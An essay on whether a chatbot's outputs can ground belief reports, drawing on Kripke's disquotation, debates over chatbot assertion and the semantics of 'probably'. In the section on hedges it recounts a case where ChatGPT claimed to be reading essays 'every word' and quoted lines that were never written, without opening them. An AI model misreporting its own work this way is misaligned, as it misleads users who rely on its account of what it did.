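# Whether language model outputs can be reported as the model's beliefs

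## The question and the terms it uses

Language models are computer systems that produce text, and their users often treat that text as a sign of what the system believes. For example, a user tells a chatbot that the car will not start, and the chatbot answers, "It's probably the battery." The user then tells a neighbour that the chatbot thinks the battery is probably at fault. The user's remark to the neighbour is a belief report, a sentence of the form "X believes (or thinks) that p". Whether such a report can be true of a language model is a question for the philosophy of language and the philosophy of mind. It also matters in practice, because the neighbour may act on what she hears.

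The user could have passed the answer on in at least three ways, each stronger than the one before:

- R1: The model thinks it is probably the battery.
- R2: The model thinks it is the battery.
- R3: The model is sure it is the battery.

A neighbour might test the battery after hearing R1 but buy a new one straight away after hearing R3. The reports differ in how they treat "probably", which is a hedge, a word or phrase that weakens a statement (others are "might", "I think" and "as far as I can tell"). *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026), a study of how language models respond to people's expressions of belief, adopts the point from linguistics that plain assertions and hedged utterances differ in how directly they commit the speaker. R1 keeps the hedge, R2 drops it, and R3 replaces it with certainty. R2 and R3 therefore attribute more commitment to the chatbot than its words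 expressed. Even R1 depends on what "probably" means after "thinks that", which is not straightforward.

All three could be read as figures of speech, like a driver's complaint that the car "doesn't want" to start. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (2024) argues against that reading in a similar case, where scientists ascribe degrees of confidence to language models. These ascriptions look like descriptions of fact, and the scientists support them with measurements, which would be odd for a figure of speech. The argument concerns only what the scientists mean, and they could mean it literally and be wrong. But if the user means R1 in the same way, R1 is a claim that can be true or false.

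### From words to belief

People ordinarily turn a speaker's words into a belief report by disquotation, which means taking a sentence the speaker sincerely uttered and reusing it after "believes that". The philosopher Saul Kripke gave the classic statement of this rule in *A Puzzle about Belief* (1979). In its simple form, a normal speaker of English who, on reflection, sincerely assents to "p" believes that p. Any suitable English sentence can replace the letter, as long as it is the same sentence in both places. Kripke thought the principle, as he intended it, was close to self-evident. It still depends on each of its conditions, and each is harder to apply when the speaker is a chatbot.

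Assent is agreement to a sentence that someone has put forward. Nobody asked the chatbot whether it agreed with "It's probably the battery", so the case needs the parallel principle that Kripke mentions in passing, which replaces assent with sincere affirmation or assertion. Philosophers dispute whether chatbots assert anything. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026), for instance, argues that chatbot outputs have meanings and can be true or false, without assuming that the chatbot performs a speech act in producing them.

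Kripke uses "normal speaker" to mean someone who uses the words of the sentence in the standard way and combines them by the usual grammar. To assent to "London is pretty" in the relevant sense, a person has to use "London" as a name for London and "is pretty" to describe it as good-looking. The condition requires command of the language but not a normal psychology, so unusual speakers could meet it. Someone who doubts that a chatbot means anything by its words, though, will deny that it meets the condition and so reject the inference from its assent to belief.

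The phrase "on reflection" guards against carelessness and passing confusion. Suppose someone assents to "Jones is a doctor" but not to "Jones is a physician". This person either does not understand one of the sentences or will correct the slip after a moment's thought, and Kripke draws no conclusion about the belief until then. A user can ask a chatbot to check its answer, and some chatbots generate reasoning before they reply. It is not obvious that either procedure does for a chatbot what a moment's thought does for the person in the example.

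Sincerity rules out lying, acting and irony. The exclusion of acting is hard to apply to chatbots because, on one account described below, everything they output is a character's lines.

Kripke also gives a stronger, biconditional form of the principle: a normal speaker who is not reticent believes that p if and only if he is disposed to assent to "p" sincerely and on reflection. The "only if" adds the converse of the simple principle, so a speaker of this kind who lacks the disposition also lacks the belief. Reticent speakers are excluded because they may keep their beliefs to themselves out of shyness, secrecy or a wish not to offend.

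In the battery example, if the chatbot meets the conditions, the simple form supports moving from the answer towards R1. It does not rule out R2, because a speaker who believes that it is the battery might still choose the weaker words. To deny R2, a reporter needs the strengthened form, which requires some assurance that the chatbot is not reticent. That assurance is hard to get. Developers can train a model to attach probability estimates to its statements, and a model trained to be cautious might output "probably" where a blunter one would leave it out.

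Kripke's own puzzle gives a further reason to rely on the simple form. Pierre, who speaks only French, hears about London and says "Londres est jolie". He then moves to an ugly part of London, learns English from his neighbours without translation, and comes to assent to "London is not pretty". He never realises that the two names refer to the same city. Disquotation, together with ordinary translation, implies that Pierre believes that London is pretty and also believes that it is not, so his beliefs contradict each other. Under the strengthened form, the reporter's own account is contradictory too. Pierre has no inclination to assent to the English sentence "London is pretty", so the reporter must say that he does not believe London is pretty, despite having already concluded from his French that he does. Nathan Salmon, in *A Note on Kripke's Puzzle about Belief*, regards the simple principle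 as very nearly true by definition and holds that Pierre's case refutes the half that the strengthened form adds.

Someone reporting the beliefs of a chatbot that gives opposite answers in two conversations is in a similar position to someone reporting Pierre's. But Pierre's answers have an innocent explanation, since he lacks a piece of information about names, while a chatbot's answers can vary without any such gap.

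Kripke also limits the principle to sentences without indexical or pronominal devices (words such as "I", "you", "it" or "here", which refer to different things on different occasions) or ambiguities that would invalidate the inference. In his example, a man who assents to "You are wonderful" need not believe that you, the reader, are wonderful. Kripke does not work out the restriction in detail because he thinks its intent is clear, and he allows ambiguous sentences as long as everyone reads them in one way throughout.

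"It's probably the battery" violates the restriction more than once. "It" refers to the cause of the trouble only because of the previous message, and "the battery" means the one in this user's car. A reporter can fix both by spelling them out, as in "The cause of the trouble with the user's car is probably its battery." This doesn't fix "probably", which is an epistemic modal, a word that relates a claim to some body of information. The sentence doesn't specify which body of information. It could be what the user typed, what the model absorbed in training, or what a mechanic could find out by opening the bonnet, and the claim might be true relative to one and false relative to another. Kripke's principle therefore does not establish R1 on its own, and anyone who wants to disquote a context-sensitive sentence needs a separate argument.

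The verb in the report may be context-sensitive as well. Dorr (2012), in *Transparency and the Context-Sensitivity of Attitude Reports*, calls a sentence context-sensitive if different speakers, all speaking literally, can commit themselves to different propositions by uttering it. In a story he adapts from the philosopher Stephen Schiffer, Shorty snatches Thelma's purse and she sees him limp away. Before a police line-up he tells an associate, "She knows that I limp", and arrives early so that she will not see him walk in. During the line-up, after she has failed to pick him out, he whispers to another associate, "She doesn't know that I limp." He is sincere both times and has no false beliefs, and Thelma has not learned or forgotten anything in between. Dorr concludes that "knows that" reports can express different things in different settings, and he extends the point to "believes that".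 He grants that a full defence would need more examples, as well as replies to philosophers who reject such arguments. If he is right, the meaning of R1 can shift at both "probably" and "thinks".

Kripke's principle also limits R1 to belief *de dicto*, where the "that"-clause gives the content of the belief. It does not cover belief *de re*, which is belief about a particular thing. Someone who assents to "The tallest foreign spy is a spy" believes that the tallest foreign spy is a spy, but may not suspect any actual person. Likewise, R1 attributes to the model the thought that the car's battery is probably at fault, but it does not follow that the model has a belief about the particular battery under this user's bonnet.

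### How a chatbot's answer comes about

Shanahan (2024) points out in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* that a large language model, in the strict sense, is a mathematical function. It takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and returns a probability for each token that might come next. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) write this probability as P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁), the probability of a token given all the tokens before it. To produce an answer, software picks a next token, appends it to the sequence, and runs the function on the longer sequence, repeating these steps until the answer is complete.

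Chatbots usually pick each word by sampling, a random draw weighted by the words' probabilities, so the same question can get different answers. If a model gives 0.7 to "battery" after "It's probably the", 0.2 to "starter" and 0.1 to other words, then over many repetitions about three answers in ten would continue with a word other than "battery". A reporter who saw only one of those answers and took it as the model's belief would report a different belief. The 0.7 is the probability of a word, not the model's confidence that the battery is at fault. If some of that probability moved to "flat", as the start of "flat battery", the number for "battery" would drop but the diagnosis would be the same.

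The probabilities come from training in two stages. In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next token in a body of text that often contains trillions of words. The result, a base model, continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. Post-training then adjusts the network, using examples of good responses and people's rankings of its outputs, to favour answers that are helpful, honest and harmless. Some critics argue from pretraining alone that a language model only predicts tokens and so cannot reason or believe. Millière and Buckner call this the redescription fallacy. These critics leave out post-training and mistake the training objective for a full description of what the system does. Millière and Buckner's objection rebuts a quick argument against R1 but gives no argument for it.

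The chatbot's text is also presented as coming from a speaker. A developer formats the input as a dialogue between a user and an "Assistant", and the model completes the Assistant's turn. In *The Persona Selection Model*, a post from the AI company Anthropic, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) describe the Assistant as something like a character in a story that the model generates, with post-training filling in the character's traits. They think it is fraught to attribute beliefs to the network but sensible to discuss the Assistant's beliefs, just as one can discuss what a person in a short story believes. They are unsure how complete this account is. Even so, it shows that "the model thinks" is ambiguous, because "the model" could mean the network, the character, or the whole product. Shanahan notes that people use "large language model" for the larger systems as well as for the function.

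Whatever the subject of a belief report, the model's answer depends on its context window. Anthropic's *Context windows*, a guide for programmers who build on its Claude models, defines this as all the text the model can refer to when generating a response, including the response itself. The guide compares the window to a working memory and distinguishes it from the text used in training. In a thread, meaning one continuing conversation with its accumulated text and any stored memory, every message and answer adds to the window. For several Claude models of 2026, the window holds up to a million tokens. Chat applications may drop the oldest text as new text arrives, and in long conversations software can replace earlier stretches with a summary. Where a model generates reasoning before its answer, the guide describes software that removes this reasoning once the user sends a new message.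 The reasoning that led a chatbot to answer "It's probably the battery" may therefore be gone by the next question, with only the answer left in the window.

Some of the text in the window comes from neither the user nor the chatbot. Developers commonly place a system prompt, a block of information and instructions, before the user's first message. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the company's apps use one at the start of every conversation to give Claude up-to-date information and encourage certain behaviours. For Claude 4.6, the prompt included a statement that Donald Trump was the current president of the United States. The programmer Simon Willison explains that the model's training data ended too early, so without that line it would deny that Trump was president. Anthropic removed the line for Claude 4.7, which had more recent training data. Did Claude 4.6 believe that Trump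 was president? The same trained network would affirm it with the line in the window and deny it without. The later system prompt for Claude Opus 5, which Willison also quotes, included a notice of some recent events and added that Claude "knows about them only from this notice". Anthropic was itself making a knowledge report about information the model had only from the window.

### Two senses of "context"

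Philosophers of language and engineers use "context" to mean different things. For philosophers, the conversational context is the information, the question under discussion and the standards in force when someone uses a sentence, and it helps determine what the sentence expresses. Engineers use "context window" for the text that a program feeds to a model, which helps cause the model's output.

The two senses of "context" overlap a good deal, since the user's message about the car belongs to both, but either can change without the other. The system prompt is in the window even if the user has never seen it and could not treat it as common ground. Conversely, the user might read the answer aloud to a mechanic, who asks whether it is certain enough to justify a tow. This raises the stakes, and perhaps the standards for calling something probable, while the text in the window stays the same.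 "It depends on context" can therefore mean that the same words would express a different claim or that the model would have produced different words, and an argument for one does not establish the other.

The first of three questions about the battery concerns the moment of the answer. Does "It's probably the battery" license R1, and could it ever license R2 or R3? Kripke's conditions matter most here, along with the extra argument that "probably" requires.

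The second arises when someone who was not part of the exchange, such as the neighbour, repeats the report. She may have information that neither the user nor the chatbot had, such as that the car is out of fuel. Can she repeat R1 in her own conversation and say something true? If she can, is she saying the same thing the user said?

The third is whether the report survives a change of context, and people and language models seem to differ most on this one. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) treats a system as having a belief to the extent that ascribing it helps predict the system's behaviour. Even by that relaxed standard, it finds the beliefs of language models unstable and far more dependent on context than those of people or animals. When new text changes a model's answer, the text may have changed what the model believes, set it playing a role, or given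 it a reason to mislead, and an observer often cannot tell which. Suppose the user now adds that the headlights are bright and the radio works, and the chatbot answers that the problem is probably the starter motor. A mechanic might change her mind on the same news, but she would go on suspecting the starter afterwards, and nobody could restore her earlier opinion by deleting a sentence. The chatbot may well go back to answering that it is the battery if the user deletes the message about the headlights or leaves it out of a new thread.

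## Whether a chatbot's answer counts as a sincere assertion

Disquotation requires a sincere assertion, and a chatbot's answer may not be one. Someone who reads "It's probably the battery" aloud from a phrasebook uses the same words without claiming anything about a car. The answer supports R1 only if the words mean something when a chatbot produces them, producing them counts as an assertion, and that assertion is sincere.

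### Whether the output means anything

In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue that a language model's words have no literal meaning. Their premises are that an expression has a literal meaning on a given occasion only if whoever produces it has the right kinds of intentions, and that language models cannot have such intentions.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye defend the premise about intentions with cases in which one sentence could say several things. Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for a flying mammal, and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Her listeners can see that it is a piece of sports equipment and think she is talking about that. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that Sita said something false, although on the listeners' reading it would be true. If so, her intention settled which kind of bat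 she was talking about. Context-sensitive words work in a similar way. "Malik is quite tall" can be true of a boy compared with other five-year-olds and false of him compared with people in general, and the speaker's intention usually settles which comparison is meant. They count modals as context-sensitive, so the argument covers "probably" as well as ambiguous words like "battery", which can also mean a group of guns or a crime.

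They set aside outputs that get their interpretation from the user's prompt, and a chatbot's answer to a message about a car that will not start can get much of its interpretation from that message. But they also hold that a speaker cannot be using one particular language's conventions without intentions. "There is something in the boot" is about a car in British English and footwear in Canadian English, and they think only the speaker's intention determines which English she is speaking.

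The intentions need not be conscious, as long as Sita's thought about the animal explains why she says "bat". Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that anything similar happens in a language model. Its tokens often don't match words or other units of meaning, and the same number encodes "bat" whichever bat is meant. They think the model learns only to predict tokens, so any implicit beliefs it had would be about which tokens go together.

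The point about numbers is weaker than it looks, because a language model can recover information that the numbering leaves out. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* describes how the transformer, the network design behind current language models, computes a further representation of each token that depends on the surrounding text. A model can therefore represent "racket" one way in a sentence about tennis and another way in a sentence about noise. This does not settle whether such a representation can play the role of an intention.

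The paper grants that chatbots probably lack communicative intentions but denies that meaning requires them. In its main example, Dr X wants a nurse to give Mary her medication at six o'clock. He looks at his watch, which reads four, points at Room 9 and says, "She should receive her medication in two hours." But Mary has swapped rooms with Jane, and the watch stopped an hour ago. A nurse who gives Jane the medication at seven can fairly claim to have followed his instructions, so his sentence had a meaning he did not intend. People can also produce single words unintentionally, as when a speaker says "tennis bat" but meant "tennis racket." The paper concludes that which word was produced depends on the mechanism that selected it and the history that connects it to earlier uses. A chatbot's output can meet that standard without any intention behind it.

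Hattiangadi and Schoubye consider a related proposal from Mandelkern and Linzen that words get their reference from a community's past use of them. A student who reads on an unreliable website that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic refers to Peano when she repeats the mistake, even if she knows nothing else about him. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply, following Kripke, that borrowing a name requires an intention to use it as others do. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to a pet aardvark has not borrowed it. Slips of the tongue are a harder case for them, because the speaker produces a meaningful word that she did not intend. They could answer that she still intended to speak English, an intention they think no chatbot has.

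If Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right, disquotation does not apply to the chatbot's answer, because the chatbot is not a normal speaker in Kripke's sense. The user would supply what they call "ersatz meaning" by pretending that a competent English speaker had produced the text. She could still learn what was wrong with her car, since the helpful reading of the text may well be true. But R1 would attribute her own interpretation to the machine.

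If the reply is right, the chatbot's answer has a content that can follow "thinks that", but nothing yet connects that content to a belief. The paper leaves open whether Claude means what it outputs. What a sentence means can differ from what the speaker believes. In Dr X's case, his sentence means that Jane should have the medication at seven, but he believes that Mary should have it at six.

### Whether producing it is an assertion

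The case that chatbots make assertions rests on their function and behavior. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, point out that being informative is arguably part of a chatbot's function. Chatbots also switch between what look like different speech acts, such as stating, asking, quoting and pretending. They defend their statements when a user challenges them and withdraw some of them when shown to be wrong. A talking clock is also informative, but it doesn't switch between speech acts, or defend or withdraw what it says.

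Williams and Bayne discuss an objection to this, which they call the attitudes objection. On many accounts, a speaker must have certain attitudes to assert something. Someone who says "N'Djamena is the capital of Chad" to test a microphone has asserted nothing. One plausible requirement is that speakers be able to believe or disbelieve what they say. They need not actually believe it, because liars make assertions. Williams and Bayne quote the philosopher Bernard Williams, who in 1973 tied assertion to "deciding to say something which does or does not mirror what you believe". Intentions matter as well, since ants whose tracks happened to spell out the sentence about Chad would not be trying to say anything.

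Williams and Bayne answer that attitudes need not be all or nothing. Philosophers disagree about whether animals and very young children have beliefs, and many would place them somewhere between having beliefs and lacking them. Researchers have found patterns of activity inside language models that track whether a statement is true and influence the models' outputs. Williams and Bayne take this as evidence of states that are at least somewhat belief-like. They conclude that chatbots are "proto-asserters", like a toddler who answers "zoo!" when someone asks what she did today. The toddler has some of the abilities that assertion requires and others only in part.

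Treating the chatbot's answer as a proto-assertion would weaken disquotation, since Kripke's principle doesn't cover partial assertion. A parent whose child points at a picture and says "dino!" may well report that she thinks it is a dinosaur. But the parent knows a great deal about the child apart from that word, and the child may have only a confused idea of what a dinosaur is. Someone relying on proto-assertion could say that the chatbot is in a state somewhat like thinking that it is probably the battery, which is a weaker claim than R1.

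Circularity is also a problem. Disquotation infers belief from assertion, but Williams and Bayne argue in the other direction, from belief-like states to something like assertion. If assertion requires a capacity for belief, anyone who doubts that chatbots have beliefs has the same reason to doubt that they make assertions, and the chatbots' outputs cannot resolve that doubt. Requiring sincerity makes the problem worse, because a sincere assertion is usually understood as one that expresses what the speaker believes. Establishing that the chatbot was sincere would therefore already establish R1.

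When a mechanic gives a diagnosis, her customers already know on other grounds that she has beliefs, and they usually have no reason to suspect her of lying, so they only need her words to learn which belief she has. Because of the circularity, a chatbot's answers cannot show that it has beliefs. But if some other kind of evidence established that it does, its answers could help show what it believes.

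Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, argue that an entity can assert only if its outputs have a descriptive function and the agents it deals with can sanction it. Neither requirement mentions belief. They argue that a base model's outputs lack a descriptive function. The outputs of a model fine-tuned for correctness or "groundedness" may have one, but users still cannot sanction the model.

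In Williams and Bayne's account of this argument, people can sanction a speaker only if they track its credibility, it is sensitive to their doing so, and losing credibility is bad for it. Butlin and Viebahn illustrate the last condition with a thermometer that has a button for reporting inaccurate readings and that cleans and recalibrates itself after enough presses. Its users track its credibility and it responds, but it has no interests that losing credibility could harm, and it seems wrong to say that it asserts the temperature. Butlin and Viebahn suggest that having interests would probably require being conscious or caring about something, and they see little reason to think that current chatbots are conscious or care about anything. Williams and Bayne take the same mixed result as support for proto-assertion. They add that a chatbot, unlike the thermometer, can defend or explain what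 it says.

On Butlin and Viebahn's account, a chatbot's answer is not an assertion, so disquotation cannot be used to infer a belief from it. A future system could meet their requirements for assertion without anyone first having to show that it had beliefs, but caring, which they require, is itself a mental state and may be just as hard to establish. The neighbour can still rely on an output whose function is to be correct, as she relies on a thermometer, without supposing that the chatbot believes anything. The account also does not rule out beliefs in a system that cannot make assertions, since people report the beliefs of dogs, which make none.

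A chatbot's words might instead be someone else's assertion. A police department that stands behind the traffic fines its software issues may be asserting through the software, and then any belief report should name the department. Williams and Bayne object that no person or organisation stands behind what a general-purpose chatbot says in ordinary conversation. Nobody at the company that built the chatbot has considered this user's car, so "the company thinks it's probably the battery" would be false.

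### Assertion as make-believe

In *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, Mallory (2023) accepts that chatbot outputs are literally meaningless and tries to explain why people who treat them as speech are not simply confused. He proposes that users are playing a game of make-believe in which the chatbot is a character and its text is a prop, an object that determines what the players should imagine. In a play, a banana can serve as the dagger that Brutus uses to stab Caesar, whatever the farmer who grew it intended. Likewise, a piece of text can count as an assertion within the game even if nobody meant anything by it.

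Mallory's main example is ELIZA, a program Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s that could imitate a psychotherapist by turning users' statements into questions. Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him build it, yet after a few exchanges she asked him to leave the room. Weizenbaum saw this as a sign of delusion. Mallory replies that the secretary could rationally imagine that the program was an intelligent agent while believing that it was not. He adds that make-believe can teach people about the real world. Someone who says that the town of Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot invites listeners to imagine a boot, but they learn where the town is.

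This view is about chatbots' speech and is separate from fictionalism about belief. It allows disquotation inside the game, where the character sincerely says that it is probably the battery, so the character thinks so. Outside the game, the answer does not support R1 as a literal claim. The neighbour might still learn something true about the system from R1, much as people learn something true about Crotone from the sentence about the boot. But everyone knows that Italy is not a boot, while the neighbour may not realise that the user is describing a character.

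Williams and Bayne object that Mallory makes chatbots too much like calculators. He finds no "metaphysically robust" difference between the linguistic abilities of the two, only that chatbots are better props. Williams and Bayne think that chatbots are closer than calculators to human speakers in substance as well as in appearance. This disagreement is about how the systems work, so how people treat chatbots cannot settle it, and the secretary's behaviour would fit either view. Mallory also limits his claim to the chatbots that existed when he wrote, and allows that later ones might have intentions or follow conventions.

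### Whether "probably" expresses a judgement

The arguments so far apply to any declarative output, but Giannakidou and Mari (2024), in *The Human and the Mechanical*, add one that applies especially to hedges. They hold that a person who asserts something has formed a "veridicality judgment", a judgement about whether it is true. A speaker who says "John must be at home" has weighed her evidence and is showing the listener her judgement. Such judgements draw on exogenous evidence, which comes from the world, and endogenous evidence, which includes the speaker's preferences and private beliefs. Giannakidou and Mari argue that machines have neither, so they can only imitate the judgement that a modal expresses. On this view, the "probably" in the chatbot's answer reflects no weighing of evidence, and R1 is false.

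Giannakidou and Mari wrote in February 2024 about ChatGPT, Google's Bard and Microsoft's Sydney. Their claim about exogenous evidence is hard to maintain for systems that use tools. Suppose a chatbot queries the car's onboard computer, receives a reading of 11.5 volts, where a fully charged battery would show about 12.6, and answers, "It's probably the battery." Evidence from this particular car helped produce that answer. They could reply that the model received only more text. But a mechanic who reads a meter also receives only a number, though her experience of batteries gives her more to connect it with.

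A chatbot may have a tool and not use it, however. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* discusses a conversation that the writer Amanda Guinzburg published in June 2025, in which she sent ChatGPT links to her essays and asked which ones to show a literary agent. ChatGPT praised them, told her that it was reading "every word", and quoted lines that she had not written, all without retrieving the essays. A chatbot can therefore sound as if it has made a considered judgement when it has no evidence, and the wording alone does not show whether it has any. An observer could learn more by changing the evidence. If the voltage were a healthy 12.6 and nothing else suggested a weak battery, but the chatbot still answered "It's probably the battery", the earlier reading probably had little effect on its use of "probably".

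The paper doubts that access to tools helps show that a chatbot intends to communicate. It argues that although retrieved documents and output from other software constrain what a model writes, the model still selects text according to the preferences it learned in training. That is a reason to deny that the chatbot is trying to communicate, but it does not show that the chatbot's hedges fail to match the strength of the evidence.

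Giannakidou and Mari's other component, endogenous evidence, makes the argument circular again. It includes private beliefs, so anyone who says that machines lack it has already assumed much of what the argument is meant to prove. Giannakidou and Mari also start from Aristotle's view that only beings with *logos*, the capacity for language and reason, can form judgements, and they hold that inanimate things lack it by definition. On that definition, no tool could give a machine *logos*, but a reader who does not accept the definition has no reason to accept the conclusion.

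### Moore's paradox

Other research examines how models handle the connection between assertion and belief when someone else is speaking. The philosopher G. E. Moore noticed that "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" can be true but is absurd to assert. The usual explanation is that a speaker who asserts the first half presents herself as believing it, then denies that belief in the second half. Disquotation relies on the same connection between assertion and belief.

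In *Assertion and Belief* (October 2026), Zheng, Cao and colleagues tested Claude Haiku 5.5 and eleven open-weight models from the Qwen3.5, K2-Horizon and Gemma 4 families. They put each of 200 propositions, such as "The side gate is closed," into a Moorean sentence ("p, but I don't believe that"), a coherent one ("p, but that's okay") and a contradiction ("p, but it isn't"). They told each model that a speaker called Robin had sincerely made the statement, then asked the model whether what she said made sense. Overall, the models accepted the coherent sentences most often, the Moorean sentences less often and the contradictions least often, which is also how people rank them. Only Haiku with reasoning switched on departed from that order. Rewording the Moorean sentences did not make any model family accept them more often, which suggests that the models were not just recognising a familiar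 string.

The researchers then changed the scenario so that a teacher asks each student to read a sentence from a worksheet and add a comment. Robin's sentence is "The side gate is closed", and she says, "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that." She is only reading the first half, so the oddity should disappear. The models' acceptance rose by an average of 53 percentage points with reasoning on and 40 with it off. For the coherent sentence, the changes were 6 and 15 points. For a Moorean sentence whose first half was not on the worksheet ("It's my turn, but I don't believe that"), they were −4 and 10. Most of the rise therefore came from the difference between reading and asserting rather than from the classroom setting.

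This could mean that the models work out what Robin must believe in order to say what she does. To test that, Zheng and colleagues used a standard model of how a listener interprets a speaker:

P(state | utterance) ∝ P(state) × P(utterance | state)

Here a state is a combination of facts about Robin's situation, including her evidence and beliefs. Under the formula, after hearing Robin, the listener gives each state a probability proportional to how likely it was beforehand multiplied by how likely Robin would be to say those words in it. If she would never say them in a certain state, the result is zero, and the listener should rule that state out however common it is.

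The researchers used 50 of the propositions and 12 possible states, and had each model rate how likely Robin was to say each of four sentences in each state. Separately, they had it rate how likely she was to be in each state, given what she had said. The two sets of ratings were often inconsistent. In one state, Robin is like a person on a glass skywalk who has good evidence that it is safe but is too frightened to believe it. The larger Qwen models, the Gemma models and Haiku all rated her as likely to say in this state that it was not safe, and ruled out her saying "It is safe, but I don't believe that." But when told that she had said this, the same models rated that state as possible.

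Without reasoning, models in each family accepted between 2% and 34% of the states that their own speaker ratings had ruled out for the Moorean sentence. With reasoning, the range rose to 27% to 58%. Only four of the 24 combinations of model and reasoning setting showed no mismatch in any state. When the models judged Moorean sentences without further context, 70% of their written reasoning went straight from a rule about assertion, or from the name of the paradox, to the answer "No". None of it worked from Robin's evidence and beliefs to what she could properly assert. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models have learned the paradox as a fact about sentences and do not derive it from what assertion requires of a speaker. They acknowledge that written reasoning may not reflect how a model reached its answer, and that larger proprietary models might behave differently. They did not give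 people the speaker and listener tasks, so it is unclear how consistent a human would be.

The study does not test whether any model is sincere, because every judgement in it concerns Robin, a fictional human. A system with no beliefs could apply a rule about Robin's sentences without error, and a person who judged Robin inconsistently could still mean everything she said herself. Testing the models in the first person would not easily settle the question. A chatbot that never outputs "It's the battery, but I don't believe that" might avoid the sentence only because people rarely write such things. Most of the models could tell Robin's assertion from her reading aloud, but this does not show which of the two a chatbot's own answer resembles.

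## What a hedged sentence says and how it may be reported

Suppose the chatbot does have beliefs and "It's probably the battery" sincerely expresses one of them. A reporter who puts that sentence after "thinks that" still needs to know what it means. Kripke's rule does not cover the sentence, because "probably" depends on some body of information. Philosophers and linguists disagree about how, though most of their accounts can accommodate R1. R2 depends on how much confidence "thinks" requires, which is a separate dispute.

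To make the accounts easier to compare, the example assumes that the chatbot has credences, which are degrees of confidence between 0 and 1. These are not next-word probabilities. Before the user mentions the headlights, the chatbot has a credence of 0.6 that the battery is at fault, 0.3 that the starter motor is, and 0.1 that a fuse is. These are the only possibilities in the example.

### Whose information counts

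Contextualists hold that the conversation supplies the missing information. Von Fintel and Gillies (2008) call this standard view "the canon". It treats "might" and "must" as ranging over possibilities, and the context determines which ones count. "It might be the fuse" is true if the relevant information leaves open a possibility in which the fuse is at fault. By a natural extension, "It's probably the battery" is true if the relevant information makes the battery more likely than not.

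It is harder to say whose information is relevant. If it is the speaker's, the chatbot could answer without finding out what anyone else knew. But suppose the neighbour, who knows that the tank is empty, replies, "No, it's out of fuel." She seems to contradict the chatbot, yet she is talking about the car, so she has not contradicted a claim about the chatbot's own information. She would contradict a claim about everyone's information, including hers, but the chatbot had no grounds for making that claim. Moss (2015), in *On the semantics and pragmatics of epistemic vocabulary*, calls this a notorious dilemma for accounts that give such sentences ordinary truth conditions.

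*Asserting Epistemic Modals* (Rudin 2021) keeps the view that a hedged sentence is about the speaker's information but changes the theory of assertion. On the usual theory, a speaker who asserts something proposes to add its content to what everyone in the conversation takes for granted, so the neighbour's "No" would reject a claim about the chatbot's information. Rudin suggests instead that a speaker presents her own knowledge as having a certain property and proposes that the shared information have it too. The chatbot would then be proposing that the shared information favour the battery, and the neighbour would refuse because she knows about the fuel.

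Relativists deny that an utterance is true or false once and for all. According to *Epistemic Modals in Context* (Egan, Hawthorne and Weatherson 2005), a single utterance of a "might" sentence can be true relative to one context of evaluation and false relative to another. If "probably" works the same way, the chatbot's answer is true as assessed by the user, who has much the same information as the chatbot, and false as assessed by the neighbour.

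Expressivists deny that a hedged sentence describes anyone's information. Yalcin (2007), in *Epistemic Modals*, borrows an example in which Cleopatra says that Antony's fleet outnumbers the enemy's. She expresses a belief, but she is talking about the fleets, not herself. Similarly, if she says that it *probably* outnumbers the enemy's, she expresses a high credence without saying that she has one. Yalcin calls this view credal expressivism and offers it as one of two ways to understand the probabilities in his theory. The other is that they measure how strongly the evidence supports a claim.

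His main evidence against treating "might" as a description of someone's ignorance is that people can make sense of "Suppose it isn't the battery and I don't know that it isn't" but not of sentences like "Suppose it isn't the battery and it might be the battery." If "might" only described what someone doesn't know, the two should mean much the same thing.

A contextualist could count the user's message and general facts about cars as the relevant information, so "It's probably the battery" could be true even if the chatbot had no states of mind. For a credal expressivist, a sincere use of "probably" expresses a credence, which a chatbot without credences could not do. On either account, R1 is true only if the chatbot has a state of mind such as a credence, because R1 is about the chatbot.

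### "Might" and "probably" after "thinks that"

In "Vann believes that Bob might be in his office", Yalcin observes, the possibilities that matter are the ones that Vann's beliefs leave open, whoever is speaking. His semantics explains this by having the verb replace the information that "might" would otherwise depend on with the believer's own. The result is a simple clause:

S believes that p might be true if and only if p is true in at least one possibility compatible with S's beliefs.

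For "probably", Yalcin uses probabilities in place of a bare set of possibilities. "Probably p" requires p to have a probability above one half. He only sketches how belief verbs would work in this setting, but the natural idea is that the probabilities represent the believer's own state. If they are credences, the clause is:

S believes that probably p if and only if Cr(p) > 1/2, where Cr(p) is S's credence in p.

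With the chatbot's credences, the two clauses give these results:

| Report | What it requires | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The model thinks it might be the fuse | Some credence in the fuse | True (0.1) |
| The model thinks it's probably the battery (R1) | More than 0.5 in the battery | True (0.6) |
| The model thinks it's probably the starter | More than 0.5 in the starter | False (0.3) |
| The model thinks it's probably not the starter | More than 0.5 in the other two together | True (0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7) |

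The threshold for "probably" has some odd effects. With credences of 0.45, 0.35 and 0.2, the battery would still be the most likely cause, but the chatbot would not think it was probably the battery. But the threshold fits Moss's view that believing something is probably so is reason enough to bet on it at even odds. At 0.6, an even-odds £10 bet on the battery has an expected gain of £2 (0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10), while at 0.45 it has an expected loss of £1.

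Neither clause requires the believer to have beliefs about its own beliefs. In Yalcin's example, a guard dog named Fido hears a noise and leaves the room, and Yalcin explains this by saying that Fido thinks there might be an intruder downstairs. On a more familiar analysis, the report means that Fido believes its own beliefs do not rule out an intruder. Yalcin finds this implausible because the report could be true even if dogs cannot have such thoughts. Similarly, someone could accept R1 while doubting that a language model has any view of its own uncertainty.

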